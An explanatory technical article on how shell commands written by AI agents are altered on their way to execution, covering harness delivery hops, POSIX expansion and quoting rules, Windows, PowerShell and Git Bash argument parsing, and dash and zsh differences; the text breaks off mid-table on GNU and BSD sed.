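# The gap between what a model means and what its shell command does

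## How a command written by a model becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer, for example by opening files, running programs or changing settings. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text, carries out the request in it and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are harnesses for programming work. A request is usually a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its fields. In one of the most common tools, the only important field holds a shell command.

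A shell is the program behind a terminal window. It reads a line of text such as `rm notes.txt` and starts the program the line names, in this case `rm`, which deletes files. The shell passes `rm` an ordered list of strings, called the argument list (argv), rather than the line itself. Here the list contains `rm`, then `notes.txt`. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) specifies how a shell must turn the line into this list.

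Before running a command, the shell rewrites the line. It puts in the values of variables (names that stand for a piece of text), replaces wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files, and turns `~` into the path of the user's home directory. This process, called expansion, lets a person delete forty log files by typing `rm *.log`. The `rm` program receives the forty file names instead of the text `*.log`.

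When a program ends, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and another number for some kind of failure. The shell returns 127 when it cannot find the program. An agent often has little besides this number and the printed output to tell it what happened. But zero only means that the program did what its arguments specified. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models solve 56 small tasks with one shell command each, and checked the resulting files instead of trusting the exit code. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the commands that failed this check had returned zero. In a pipeline, the exit code comes by default from the last program alone. For example, in `pytest | tail -5`, `pytest` runs a project's tests and `tail` prints the last five lines of the output, so the line returns zero even when every test fails.

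### Four ways to miss an intention

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and the agent deletes something else. The model may have had the wrong goal. For example, if it mistook the folder `data` for build files and wrote a correct command to delete it, more care with the shell would not have prevented the error.

A model can also have the right goal but write the wrong command. For example, a model that means to delete a folder called `build output` might write `rm -r build output`, which names two paths, `build` and `output`. This is a generation error, because the command does not express the model's intention in the shell that the harness described to it.

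A delivery error starts from a correct command. The model wrote `rm -r "build output"`, with the quotes that hold the name together, and some program between the model and `rm` dropped them. The result on disk is the same as if the model had left the quotes out.

Finally, a correct command can arrive intact and still have an unintended effect because of the state of the machine. `mv report.txt archive` moves the file into the folder `archive` if that folder exists. If it does not, the command renames the file to `archive`, and a second `mv` to that name overwrites the first file.

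Distinguishing generation errors from delivery errors matters because their remedies are largely different. A better model makes fewer generation errors but can do little about a harness that strips quotes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, separate the two by treating the emitted command as the intention. They ask what the command means under the rules in the tool's description, and whether that is what the program received. If the command was already wrong for its shell and ran as written, they count a generation error. This narrow sense of "intention" deliberately leaves out the user's goal. Its advantage is that anyone can determine the intention by parsing the command, without having to guess what the model meant.

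A session transcript does not show which kind of error occurred, because it records only the command the model wrote and the result that came back, not what the programs in between received. Many of these errors also leave no trace in the result. Yang and colleagues call a change silent when the result contains neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quoting. The agent then continues as if the step had worked.

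### Five hops from the model to the program

The delivery path is the sequence of programs that a command passes through between the model's output and the program that acts. At each hop, one program writes the command out and the next parses it. Yang and colleagues, who call this the execution path, count five hops. A search for the phrase "old plan" in a file passes through all five.

1. Tool serialization. The model's call is usually JSON, a text format in which a double quote inside a string needs a backslash in front. The model emits `"grep \"old plan\" notes.txt"`, and the harness decodes this to `grep "old plan" notes.txt`.
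2. Host wrapper. The harness places the command inside a longer one that starts a shell, for instance as the text after `bash -c`, sometimes with lines of its own before or after it.
3. Shell parse. Bash, the usual shell on Linux, turns the text into an argument list: `grep`, `old plan`, `notes.txt`.
4. Process interface. The operating system starts `grep` and hands over the list. On Linux and macOS the strings stay separate; Windows joins them into one line that the new program has to cut up again.
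5. Target parser. `grep` interprets its arguments. It reads `old plan` as a search pattern with its own special characters, and it would read an argument that begins with a dash as an option.

Yang and colleagues also developed a method for finding the first hop that changed a call. To test it, they built a path on Windows that delivered 24 test commands unchanged, then injected seven known faults one at a time. Of the 168 deliveries with a fault, 30 reached the target program in a changed form, and the method identified the right hop for all 30. Faults at the target parser caused 13 of these changes, faults at the host wrapper caused 8, and faults at each of the other three hops caused 3. Because the researchers planted the faults, these figures don't measure how often such faults occur in working harnesses.

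A hop can damage a command in a few recurring ways. It can remove quotes, so that the JavaScript fragment `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. It can expand something that an earlier hop had delivered as plain text. It can also cut a long command short, stop at the first line break, drop an argument, or split one in two.

Li and colleagues read the source code of six public agent systems, each at a fixed version, and found six different ways for a harness to pass on a model's command for execution.

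| System | What the harness does with the model's command |
|---|---|
| Codex | passes it as the text after a shell's `-c` or `-lc` option |
| SWE-agent | enters it into a Bash session that stays open |
| LangChain | writes it to a shell's standard input |
| Terminal-Bench | types it into an interactive shell through tmux, a terminal manager |
| OpenHands | cuts it into an argument list itself and starts the program without a shell |
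| AutoGen | writes the generated code to a temporary file and runs the file |

These choices change what a command does. A variable that the model sets in one call is still set in the next only if the harness keeps the same shell session open. If the harness starts programs without a shell, nothing expands `*.log`, and the program receives it as five literal characters.

### The order in which a shell rewrites a command

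POSIX fixes the order in which a shell processes a command. The shell first splits the line into tokens, taking note of quotes. It then expands tildes, variables, command substitutions and arithmetic in a single pass from left to right. Next, it performs word splitting, globbing (wildcard expansion) and quote removal, in that order, and runs the command. Bash adds brace expansion before these expansions, turning `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*. GNU is the free-software project that maintains Bash and the basic commands on most Linux systems. In the traces below, a vertical bar marks the boundary between words.

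The shell tokenizes a command as written, before any expansion. Outside quotes, spaces and tabs separate words, and characters such as `;`, `|`, `&`, `<` and `>` are operators. Expansion happens later, so the shell treats an operator character in a variable's value as ordinary text. If `name` holds `a; b`, then `rm $name` tries to delete two files called `a;` and `b`, and does not run a program called `b`.

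Quotes tell the shell to take characters literally, and the kinds of quotes differ in strength. A backslash protects the one character after it. Single quotes protect everything between them, with the awkward consequence that a single quote cannot appear inside; writers close the quotes, add `\'` and open them again, as in `'it'\''s'`. Double quotes protect spaces and wildcards but leave the dollar sign, the backquote and, before certain characters, the backslash with their special meanings. So a price in a commit message, the note that the version-control program `git` stores with each change, comes out differently under the two:

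```
as written       git commit -m "Cut the price to $50"
git receives     git | commit | -m | Cut the price to 0

as written       git commit -m 'Cut the price to $50'
git receives     git | commit | -m | Cut the price to $50
```

In the first line, the shell reads `$50` as `$5`, the fifth argument of the current script, followed by a zero. There is no fifth argument, so only the zero remains. `git` stores the wrong message and returns exit code 0.

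Even inside double quotes, the shell runs any text between backquotes as a command and substitutes its output. `$(...)` does the same. One task set by Li and colleagues was to write a file containing a backslash, the word `date` between backquotes, both kinds of quotes and the text `$(pwd)`. A naive `echo` with double quotes runs the `date` program and writes today's date into the file, replaces `$(pwd)` with the path of the current folder, and ends the string early at the first inner double quote. Language models often write Markdown, which marks code with backquotes, so if a model mentions `make clean` this way in a double-quoted commit message, the shell runs `make clean`.

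A here-document feeds the lines after `<<EOF` to a program until a line that reads `EOF`, and the shell expands variables and commands in those lines. If any part of the first marker is quoted, as in `<<'EOF'`, the shell does not expand anything in the text. If an agent writes a script this way and forgets the quotes, the shell replaces the script's variables with the values they have at the time of writing.

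Tilde expansion comes next. It applies only to an unquoted `~` at the start of a word or, in an assignment, after the equals sign or a colon. A folder literally named `~` is dangerous to remove, because an unquoted `~` in the removal command expands to the home directory. Such a folder is easy to create by accident. For example, `mkdir -p "~/backup"` creates one in the current directory because the quotes prevent expansion.

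```
as written         rm -rf ~
tokens             rm | -rf | ~
tilde expansion    rm | -rf | /home/ana
rm receives        rm | -rf | /home/ana

as written         rm -rf ./~
rm receives        rm | -rf | ./~
```

The options `-rf` tell `rm` to delete folders and all their contents without asking for confirmation. In the first command, the shell replaces the stray folder's name, `~`, with the path of the home directory before `rm` starts. In the second, the word begins with a dot, so the shell doesn't expand the `~` and `rm` deletes the right folder. Quoting the `~` would also work.

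Variables expand in the same pass as tildes, and so does arithmetic, where `$((5 * 3))` becomes `15`. The value of an unquoted variable then goes through word splitting, which cuts it at spaces, tabs and line breaks. Take a variable `f` that holds `my notes.txt`:

```
as written            rm $f
tokens                rm | $f
variable expansion    rm | my notes.txt
word splitting        rm | my | notes.txt
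rm receives           rm | my | notes.txt

as written            rm "$f"
rm receives           rm | my notes.txt
```

If neither `my` nor `notes.txt` exists, `rm` only prints an error. If another file is called `notes.txt`, `rm` deletes it, and with the `-f` option it prints no error about the missing `my`.

In the next step, globbing, the shell compares each word that contains an unquoted `*`, `?` or `[` with the file names on disk and replaces it with all the names that match, in sorted order. An asterisk does not match a slash or the leading dot of a hidden file's name. If nothing matches, the pattern stays as it is, so `rm *.log` in a folder without logs tries to delete a file literally named `*.log`. Splitting is already over, so a matching name such as `my notes.txt` stays whole. This is why `rm *` handles names with spaces and `rm $f` does not. Because globbing also comes after variable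 expansion, a wildcard from an unquoted variable is still active. If `f` holds a single asterisk, `rm $f` deletes every visible file in the folder.

Quote removal is the last rewriting step, and it removes only the quotes that were in the original line. Quotes inside a variable's value are ordinary characters. If a model sets `opts='-m "two words"'` and then runs `git commit $opts`, git receives `-m`, `"two` and `words"` as three separate arguments.

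Then the shell opens any files named after `<` or `>` before starting the program. Opening an existing file with `>` empties it, so `sort names.txt > names.txt` gives `sort` an empty file, leaves an empty file behind and returns zero. If a command fails, the shell by default goes on to the next one. In `cd build; rm -rf *`, if the `build` folder is missing, `cd` fails and `rm` clears out whatever folder the shell was already in. With `&&` in place of the semicolon, the second command runs only if the first succeeds.

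One more trap lies beyond the shell, in the target parser. Consider a folder that holds a stray file named `-r`, a subfolder `src` and a file `todo.txt`:

```
as written     rm *
tokens         rm | *
globbing       rm | -r | src | todo.txt
rm receives    rm | -r | src | todo.txt
```

By default, `rm` does not delete folders, but its first argument here is the stray file's name, `-r`, which is identical to the option that allows it to. `rm` therefore deletes `src` and its contents and leaves the file `-r` in place. Quoting does not help, because `rm` never receives the quotes. GNU documents a remedy, the argument `--`, which makes a program treat everything after it as a name. `rm -- *` is therefore safe, and so is `rm ./*`, which puts `./` before every name so that none starts with a hyphen.

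### Empty variables and the protection of the root directory

In most programming languages, a reference to a variable that does not exist stops the program. A shell substitutes the value "if any", puts nothing in its place when there is none, and carries on. Scripts depend on this. In `cc $EXTRA main.c`, the writer can leave `EXTRA` unset, and the unquoted word then vanishes from the argument list altogether, so that an optional setting needs no special handling. The trouble starts when the variable is part of a longer word:

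```
as written            rm -rf $DIR/*
tokens                rm | -rf | $DIR/*
variable expansion    rm | -rf | /*
word splitting        no change
globbing              rm | -rf | /bin | /boot | /etc | /home | ...
```

The path `/` is the root directory, which contains every other file on the machine. Double quotes don't prevent the problem, because `"$DIR"/*` also becomes `/*`. An ordinary user doesn't have permission to delete most system folders, so the command mainly deletes the user's own files under `/home`.

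POSIX has guards against unset and empty variables, but they cover different cases. The option `set -u` makes the shell stop at an unset variable, but it is off by default and doesn't catch a variable that is set but empty. Empty variables are common. For example, `DIR=$(find_folder)` leaves `DIR` set but empty whenever `find_folder` prints nothing. Of these guards, only the form `${DIR:?}`, with both the colon and the question mark, catches both cases.

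| Written form | `DIR` unset | `DIR` set to empty text |
|---|---|---|
| `$DIR/*` | becomes `/*` | becomes `/*` |
| `$DIR/*` after `set -u` | shell stops the command | becomes `/*` |
| `${DIR?}/*` | shell stops the command | becomes `/*` |
| `${DIR:?}/*` | shell stops the command | shell stops the command |

The version of `rm` on most Linux systems also has a guard. GNU's *Treating / specially* explains that `rm` normally refuses to delete any directory that resolves to `/`, and gives the example of a command with one misplaced space, `rm -rf / tmp/junk`. Empty variables were part of the reason for such a rule. *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete*, a question-and-answer thread about the rule's history, quotes a defect report that John Beck sent to the POSIX editors in March 2003. Beck described scripts with lines such as `rm -rf $VARIABLE1/$VARIABLE2`, which become `rm -rf /`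 when neither variable has a value. GNU added the `--preserve-root` option that November and made it the default in September 2006.

The guard that stops `rm` from deleting the root directory does not cover `/*`, because the shell replaces the asterisk before `rm` starts. `rm` receives `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on, none of which is the root directory, with no indication that they came from a wildcard. A stricter setting, `--preserve-root=all`, rejects any argument that is on a different file system from its parent folder, so it would protect `/home` only on a machine that keeps home directories on a separate file system. The commands `chmod` and `chown`, which change permissions and ownership, have no such protection unless the user asks for it. GNU considers running them on the root directory arguably more dangerous than running `rm` there, because they work faster and so do more damage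 before anyone interrupts them.

### A second parser

Often a second shell reads the command after the first. `ssh host "..."` sends a command to a shell on another machine, `docker exec` with `sh -c "..."` sends one to a shell inside a container (an isolated environment on the same machine), and automated test services wrap commands in a similar way. Li and colleagues collected 17 public reports of agents that built a faulty command, and five of them involved a second parser.

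The first shell treats the quoted part as one string, and inside double quotes it still expands the dollar signs. Suppose that a server keeps its websites under `/srv`, and that the variable `APP` has a value on the server and none on the developer's laptop:

```
as written              ssh host "rm -rf /srv/$APP/*"
expansion on laptop     ssh | host | rm -rf /srv//*
tokens on server        rm | -rf | /srv//*
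globbing on server      rm | -rf | /srv//blog | /srv//shop | ...
```

Double quotes prevent wildcard expansion but not variable expansion, so the laptop's shell replaced `$APP` with its own empty value and left the asterisk unchanged. The server's shell then received a pattern that matches every site, because two slashes in a row count as one. With single quotes, `$APP` would have reached the server unchanged, and the server's shell would have filled in the right value.

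A second parser also turns data back into syntax. The earlier rule that an operator inside a value has no force holds for one reading only. When the text reaches another shell, that shell tokenizes it from the start, and a semicolon that was part of a file name now separates two commands. Quotes suffer in the same way. Say a harness takes the model's reply and pastes it, without any escaping, between the double quotes of `bash -c "..."`:

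```
model writes           echo "hello world"
harness builds         bash -c "echo "hello world""
outer shell passes     bash | -c | echo hello | world
inner shell runs       echo | hello
```

The model's first quote mark closes the harness's string, so the inner shell prints only `hello`. The word `world` becomes a separate argument that `echo` never receives, and nothing reports an error.

Each extra parser requires another layer of escaping. If every parser turns two backslashes into one, the model has to write 2^k backslashes to produce one literal backslash after k parsers. For example, a `grep` search for one backslash passes through the JSON decoder, the shell's double-quote processing and grep's own pattern parser, so the model has to write eight.

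A quoting mistake of this sort is a generation error if the model added the second parser itself, for example by writing `ssh host "..."`, because the command shows that two shells will read the text. It is a delivery error if the harness added the wrapper and the tool description doesn't mention it, because the model wrote a correct command for the shell described to it.

### Why the rules are hard to apply by eye

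The individual rules are not difficult, but their combination is. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) gives a precise account of why. It presents Smoosh, a shell that doubles as a formal semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each construct does, one small step at a time. Greenberg and Blatt note that expansion can very easily produce too many or too few arguments, and they cite a script in the Steam gaming software that wiped users' drives because of a misunderstanding of expansion.

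In an ordinary programming language, a reader can work out an expression from the values of its parts. Greenberg and Blatt name three things that make shell expansion harder to model. One is that expansion can depend on the rest of the language. The shell has to run `cat` to know which arguments `rm $(cat list.txt)` will pass, and that inner command goes through expansion too. Another is that expansion runs in stages, so a result can come too late for the rule that would have applied to it. In their example, if the variable `usr` holds `root`, `echo ~$usr` prints `~root`, although `echo ~root` prints the home directory of the user `root`. This happens because the shell looks for a user name after the tilde before it replaces `$usr` with its value.

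Third, the same text expands differently in different places. If `$f` holds a file name with spaces, `copy=$f` keeps the name whole because assignments skip word splitting, but `rm $f` splits it into separate arguments. Someone checking a command by eye has to consider the position and quoting of each word, and also needs information that often isn't in the command, namely the current value of every variable and the files in the folder at that moment.

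Shells also do not all follow the same rules. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant places where the POSIX standard calls a behavior "unspecified" and 17 where it calls one "undefined". They also ran the 418 tests in the official POSIX test suite that do not depend on language settings. Smoosh passed them all. Bash failed 4 in its strict POSIX mode and 8 outside it. Dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, failed 20, and three other shells failed between 22 and 35; zsh could not run the suite. These were the versions in Debian 9. The suite is designed to test obscure cases, so dash's 20 failures do not mean that one in twenty everyday commands behaves differently under it.

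Some of the disagreements between shells show up in a short program. The `break` command exits a loop. Greenberg and Blatt put it inside a function that a loop calls, followed by an instruction to print `hi`. Most of the shells they tried ignore the `break`, because the loop is outside the function, and print `hi`. Zsh and the old Bash 3.2 that came with Apple's OS X exit the loop and print nothing.

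## How Windows shells and other platforms read the same command differently

Bash, dash and zsh differ in many details, but on Linux and macOS each passes the new program a list of separate arguments. A Windows program instead receives a single string verbatim, as Julio (2020) stresses, and has to split it into arguments itself.

On Windows, a program that launches another joins the arguments into one string, which the launched program must split again. Most programmers never see the splitting, because the C runtime, a library that comes with the compiler, does it before the program's own code begins. Microsoft's *Everyone quotes command line arguments the wrong way* calls the result an "illusion of multiple command line arguments". The illusion lasts only while both programs follow the same rules, and nothing enforces that. null program's *The wild west of Windows command line parsing* (2022)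 found that there is no standard way of splitting, not even an informal one, and that Microsoft's own C runtimes differ. Even so, most Windows programs follow one convention in practice.

### Backslashes before a double quote

In this convention, spaces and tabs separate arguments, and double quotes hold an argument together. Including a double quote inside an argument is harder. According to Microsoft's *Parsing C command-line arguments*, backslashes are ordinary characters unless a run of them comes directly before a double quote. In such a run, each pair becomes one backslash. If the number of backslashes is even, the quote opens or closes a quoted part. If it is odd, the leftover backslash makes the quote a literal character.

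| On the command line | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| `a\\\b` | `a\\\b` |
| `a\\\"b` | `a\"b` |
| `a\\\\"b c"` | `a\\b c` |

The rule has an unpleasant effect on Windows folder paths, which people often write with a backslash at the end. The option `-C` tells git which folder to work in:

```
as written      git -C "C:\My Files\" status
git receives    git | -C | C:\My Files" status
```

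The last backslash turns the closing quote into a literal character, so the argument continues to the end of the line and includes `status`. With two backslashes at the end, git would receive the right path and subcommand.

To pass a string safely, a program has to apply the rule in reverse. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the text that must appear on the command line so that a program receives the string s:

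```
native(s) =   ""                          if s is empty
              " + esc(s) + β(s) + "       if s contains white space
              esc(s)                      otherwise
```

The plus signs join the pieces. The function esc(s) puts a backslash before every double quote in s and doubles any backslashes directly before that quote. So n backslashes and a quote become 2n + 1 backslashes and a quote, which the C runtime turns back into the original. β(s) repeats the backslashes at the end of s, so an even number of them precede the closing quote and it still closes the argument.

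| String to deliver | Text on the command line |
|---|---|
| empty string | `""` |
| `print("hi")` | `print(\"hi\")` |
| `C:\My Files\` | `"C:\My Files\\"` |
| `C:\src\` | `C:\src\` |

The last path needs no quotes, so it has no closing quote that a backslash could escape. A simpler convention would have left backslashes alone and doubled the inner quotes. But Microsoft (2010) said on a developer blog that the existing rule "can't change", because the company had already shipped and documented it.

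### Text replacement in cmd.exe

Windows has two command shells of its own, the older `cmd.exe` and PowerShell. They share some punctuation with Bash but use it differently.

| | Bash | cmd.exe | Windows PowerShell 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | `$NAME` | `%NAME%` | `$env:NAME` |
| Escape character | backslash | caret | backquote |
| Single quotes | make text literal | ordinary characters | make text literal |
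| `a && b` | runs `b` if `a` succeeds | runs `b` if `a` succeeds | syntax error |
| `*.log` given to an outside program | shell expands it | passes on unchanged | passes on unchanged |

`cmd.exe` replaces variables, acts on operators such as `&` and `>`, and passes on the rest of the line as text without dividing it into arguments. A model may write `rmdir /s /q 'old build'`, with Bash-style quotes, to delete one folder, but `cmd.exe` treats single quotes as ordinary text, so `rmdir` looks for two folders, `'old` and `build'`.

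Double quotes protect operators but not percent signs, so `"%PATH%"` still becomes the list of program folders. `cmd.exe` also knows nothing of the C runtime's `\"`. A backslash in front of a double quote does not stop the quote from switching protection on or off. A commit message that follows the C runtime's rule perfectly can therefore come apart:

```
as written         git commit -m "Rename \"Q&A\" page"
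first command      git commit -m "Rename \"Q
second command     A\" page"
git receives       git | commit | -m | Rename "Q
```

To `cmd.exe`, the `&` is outside the quotes and separates two commands. The second fails with an error, but by then git has stored a commit with half a message. Microsoft's advice is to escape the argument for the C runtime, then put a caret before every character that is special to `cmd.exe`, including the quotes:

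```
git commit -m ^"Rename \^"Q^&A\^" page^"
```

According to null program, Deley's guide is the closest thing to an authoritative text. In it, Deley explains that `cmd.exe` first turns `\^"` into `\"`, and the C runtime then turns that into a literal quote.

A quoted string in `cmd.exe` cannot span several lines, because the shell ends a command at the first line break. Agents often use `python -c` to pass Python a short program. If the model writes `python -c "` and starts the program on the next line, Python receives an empty program, runs it and returns zero, the exit code for success.

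Batch files, which are scripts for `cmd.exe`, have additional rules. A variable without a value stays in the line as typed at the prompt but disappears in a batch file, so if `OUT` has no value, `del /s /q "%OUT%\*"` in a batch file becomes a command to delete every file on the current drive. A literal percent sign needs doubling in a batch file but not at the prompt. Unquoted commas, semicolons and equals signs also separate batch arguments, so `build.cmd mode=fast` supplies `mode` as `%1` and `fast` as `%2`.

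`cmd.exe` inserts a batch argument into the script's text before it looks for operators. If a script contains `echo %1` and the argument is `Q&A`, the shell prints `Q` and then tries to run a program called `A`. A caret that escaped the `&` in the original command doesn't prevent this, because `cmd.exe` has already removed it. Agents use batch files more often than is obvious from their commands, because on Windows the usual JavaScript package tools, `npm`, `npx` and `yarn`, start through them. Yang and colleagues found that these batch files changed some of the arguments they tested.

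### Windows PowerShell 5.1 and its successors

Windows comes with PowerShell 5.1, while PowerShell 7 is a separate installation. Both treat the backslash as an ordinary character and use the backquote for escaping, which is awkward for models that mark code with backquotes. In PowerShell, a backquote followed by `n` means a line break:

```
as written         git commit -m "Delete `node_modules` folder"
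Bash passes        git | commit | -m | Delete  folder
PowerShell passes  git | commit | -m | Delete (line break)ode_modules folder
```

Bash finds no program called `node_modules` and puts nothing in its place. Both shells go on to make the commit.

According to Microsoft, PowerShell treats curly quotes as normal quotation marks. So in a message such as `'It’s done'`, the curly apostrophe ends the string, and PowerShell reports that the last quote is unmatched.

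PowerShell 5.1 rejects a line containing `&&` before running any of it, while PowerShell 7 accepts the operator. A model that gets the error may switch to a semicolon, which lets a deletion run even if the `cd` before it failed.

Even a command that PowerShell reads correctly can change on the way out. As Microsoft's *about_Parsing* describes, PowerShell first parses the arguments and then joins them into a single string for the outside program. Version 5.1 puts quotes around an argument that contains spaces, but does not escape the quotes within it:

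```
model writes          python -c 'print("hi")'
PowerShell parses     python | -c | print("hi")
PowerShell passes on  python -c print("hi")
Python receives       python | -c | print(hi)
```

Python stops with an error because no variable called `hi` is defined. Other programs accept the altered text without an error. For example, the commit message `Rename "old" to "new"` goes through the same steps and arrives as `Rename old to new`.

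PowerShell 5.1 also drops empty arguments. `git config user.name ''` should set the user's name to an empty string, but git receives only `git config user.name`, which prints the current name and returns zero if one is set.

PowerShell 7.3 fixed both faults for most programs, so they now receive quotes and empty arguments intact. But a command that compensated for the old behavior is now wrong. Under version 5.1, the writer must type `python -c 'print(\"hi\")'`; under 7.3, Python receives those backslashes and reports a syntax error. Microsoft kept the old method for `cmd.exe`, for files ending in `.bat` and `.cmd`, and for several kinds of script. PowerShell 7.3.1 added the database tool `sqlcmd.exe` to these exceptions, according to Microsoft. To write a correct command, a model therefore needs the PowerShell version and the type of file the command will start.

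PowerShell's own commands expand a leading `~` to the home directory, but PowerShell passes the character unchanged to outside programs. On Windows, `rm` is an alias for PowerShell's `Remove-Item`, which interprets the path after the shell has removed any quotes. As a result, `rm -r '~'` refers to the home directory, not to a folder named `~` as it would in Bash. The PowerShell command that refers to the folder is `rm -r .\~`. PowerShell 7.5 introduced an experimental feature that expands the tilde for outside programs as well (Microsoft, 2025).

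### One Windows shell inside another

When PowerShell calls `cmd.exe`, it removes quotes that `cmd.exe` needs. Microsoft gives the example `cmd /c echo "a|b"`. Because the quoted text contains no space, PowerShell passes it on without the quotes. `cmd.exe` then treats the vertical bar as a pipe and reports that it can't find a program called `b`. Putting `--%` before the arguments makes PowerShell pass the rest of the line almost unchanged, though it still expands variables written as `%NAME%`. PowerShell 7.3 changed how arguments are passed, but `cmd.exe` is exempt from the change, so the example still fails there without `--%`.

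A harness can cause a similar loss when it starts PowerShell. Aider, a harness for programming, appends the model's text after `powershell.exe -Command`. Yang and colleagues reproduced this arrangement and passed it a file name with parentheses and an ampersand:

```
model writes         pytest "test_app (v2) & more.py"
harness builds       powershell.exe -Command pytest "test_app (v2) & more.py"
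PowerShell parses    pytest test_app (v2) & more.py
```

`powershell.exe` is a Windows program, so it splits its command line and removes the quotes before it interprets the rest as a script. Without the quotes, the `&` causes a syntax error. The model receives an error about an ampersand even though the command was valid PowerShell. If the text had survived this step, PowerShell would have parsed it and joined the arguments again for `pytest`, and quotes could have been lost there too.

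When a PowerShell command is run from Bash, the dollar sign is the usual problem. In `powershell -Command "ls $env:TEMP"`, Bash treats `$env` as its own variable, which is unset, so PowerShell receives `ls :TEMP`. Single quotes around the PowerShell text prevent this.

### Git Bash and its imitation of Unix

Git for Windows includes Git Bash, a Windows version of Bash that many harnesses use so that models can write commands in Bash, the shell language they write best. Since spring 2026, Claude Code has used PowerShell when Bash is absent, according to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026). A model in the same harness may therefore have to write Bash on one Windows computer and PowerShell on another.

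Git Bash runs on the MSYS2 runtime, a library that imitates Unix on Windows and derives from an older project called Cygwin. When a Windows program starts `bash.exe`, this library has to split the command line, and it doesn't follow Microsoft's convention. Provine (2019), in *Command line processing in dcrt0.cc does not match Microsoft parsing rules*, showed the difference with a small program in the language Go that ran a script through Cygwin's Bash:

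```
Go program passes    foo | bar"baz | bat
command line built   bash.exe test.sh foo bar\"baz bat
script receives      foo | bar\baz bat
```

Go had escaped the quote with a backslash, as Microsoft prescribes. Cygwin treated the backslash as an ordinary character and the quote as the start of a quoted section, which joined two arguments into one. In the discussion that Provine started, Brian Inglis defended the design, saying that Windows shells don't expand wildcards, so Cygwin has to do it, as a Unix shell would. Provine replied that Cygwin could apply Microsoft's rules when the caller was not a Cygwin program.

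A fix would also break commands that rely on the present behavior. Schindelin (2021), in *[PATCH v6] Cygwin*, reviewed a proposed new parser as the maintainer of Git for Windows. He had run into the differences himself more than once, but asked for the new rules to be optional because he had to keep the setups of "millions of users" working. The security researcher splitline later found that Cygwin still read `\"` in its own way and turned two arguments into four.

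Two further faults in the runtime affect harnesses that pass a whole command to Git Bash as one quoted argument. Yang and colleagues found that it merges pairs of backslashes. Documents in the typesetting language LaTeX contain commands such as `\begin`, and a search for one needs two backslashes because `grep` gives a single one a special meaning:

```
model writes        grep '\\begin' thesis.tex
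runtime delivers    grep '\begin' thesis.tex
grep receives       grep | \begin | thesis.tex
```

In a `grep` pattern, `\b` stands for the edge of a word. The altered command looks for a word starting with `egin`, finds none and prints nothing, as if the document contained no `\begin`. Single quotes would have protected the backslashes from Bash, but the runtime merges the backslashes before Bash reads the line. Dmitry (2002) made a similar complaint about having to write four backslashes when the editor XEmacs started `bash -c`.

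The runtime also truncates long quoted arguments. Houder (2014), in *Bash silently truncates the Command Line when called programatically via CreateProcess*, measured the limit in Cygwin at 8,186 bytes and found that arguments without quotes passed in full. The truncation happened because the wildcard code set aside a fixed amount of memory for a pattern. Yang and colleagues found that Git Bash truncated quoted arguments at 8,186 UTF-16 code units, or 8,186 characters of English text. An agent can easily exceed this limit by writing a whole source file through a here-document.

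Git also needed a special case for starting `sh`, which Schindelin added because the runtime expanded wildcards and interpreted backslashes that were meant literally. For example, `git clone \\server\repo`, which copies a project from a network folder, failed.

When Git Bash starts an ordinary Windows program, its runtime rewrites arguments that look like Unix paths. In an example from MSYS2's *Filesystem Paths*, `--dir=/foo` reaches Python as `--dir=C:/msys64/foo`. This is often helpful, but the runtime can mistake other arguments for paths. Dunstan, in *pgsql*, reported that recent versions tried to convert the `/c` in `cmd /c`, the switch that tells `cmd.exe` to run a command. The variable `MSYS2_ARG_CONV_EXCL` turns off the conversion for chosen arguments, or for all of them if its value is `*`.

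### Bash, dash and zsh

The splitting problem doesn't occur on Linux and macOS, but a harness can still run a command in a different shell from the one the model wrote it for. On Linux, Aider prompts the model for Bash and runs the result with `/bin/sh`, which is dash on Debian and Ubuntu. Some Bash commands then fail visibly. One is `set -o pipefail`, which makes a pipeline report failure if any program in it fails, so `pytest | tail -5` no longer returns zero when tests fail. The version of dash that Yang and colleagues tested rejected the option and stopped there, although the 2024 edition of POSIX includes it.

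Other Bash features mean something else in dash. In Bash, `make &> build.log` runs `make` and saves its output and errors in a file. Dash treats the `&` as the background operator, so it runs `make` in the background, creates an empty `build.log` and returns zero at once. A following `&& ./deploy` would start before the build had finished, even if the build later failed. Dash also lacks brace expansion, so `mkdir -p src/{api,ui}` creates a single folder called `{api,ui}` inside `src`.

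Zsh, the default shell on macOS, differs from Bash in ways that sometimes make a command safer. It does not split an unquoted variable at spaces, so if `f` holds `my notes.txt`, `rm $f` deletes the right file. But if `files` holds the string `a.txt b.txt`, meant as two names, `rm $files` looks for a single file called `a.txt b.txt`. When a wildcard matches nothing, Bash passes the pattern on as text, while zsh reports an error and doesn't run the command. So `pip install requests[socks]`, which installs a Python package with an optional extra, normally works in Bash but fails in zsh, because square brackets form a wildcard pattern.

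Array numbering is a more dangerous difference. An array is a variable that holds several values, which Bash numbers from 0 and zsh from 1. In zsh, `${old[0]}` is empty by default, so `rm -rf "build/${old[0]}"` deletes everything in `build` instead of only the first item listed in `old`.

The same shell can also behave differently when a harness types into it. An interactive Bash performs history expansion, which replaces an exclamation mark and the text after it with an earlier command, even inside double quotes. `!important` is ordinary CSS, but if an agent enters `echo "color: red !important" >> style.css`, Bash searches its history for a command starting with `important`. Usually it finds none, prints `event not found` and drops the line. The same command works when passed to `bash -c`. Yang and colleagues observed this failure with Terminus-2, which types its commands. Tabs cause trouble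 there too, because an interactive shell treats a tab as a request to complete a word. A build file for `make`, which requires tabs at the start of certain lines, can end up without them.

### GNU and BSD tools

Even if the shell delivers the right arguments, the program may interpret them differently on another platform. Most Linux systems have the GNU versions of common commands, while macOS has versions from BSD, a family of Unix systems. The best-known difference is in `sed -i`, which edits a file in place. BSD's `sed` requires a separate argument after `-i` that gives the ending for the backup file's name, or an empty string for no backup. GNU's `sed` accepts an ending only if it is attached to the option.

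| Command | GNU `sed` | BSD `sed` |
|---|---|---|
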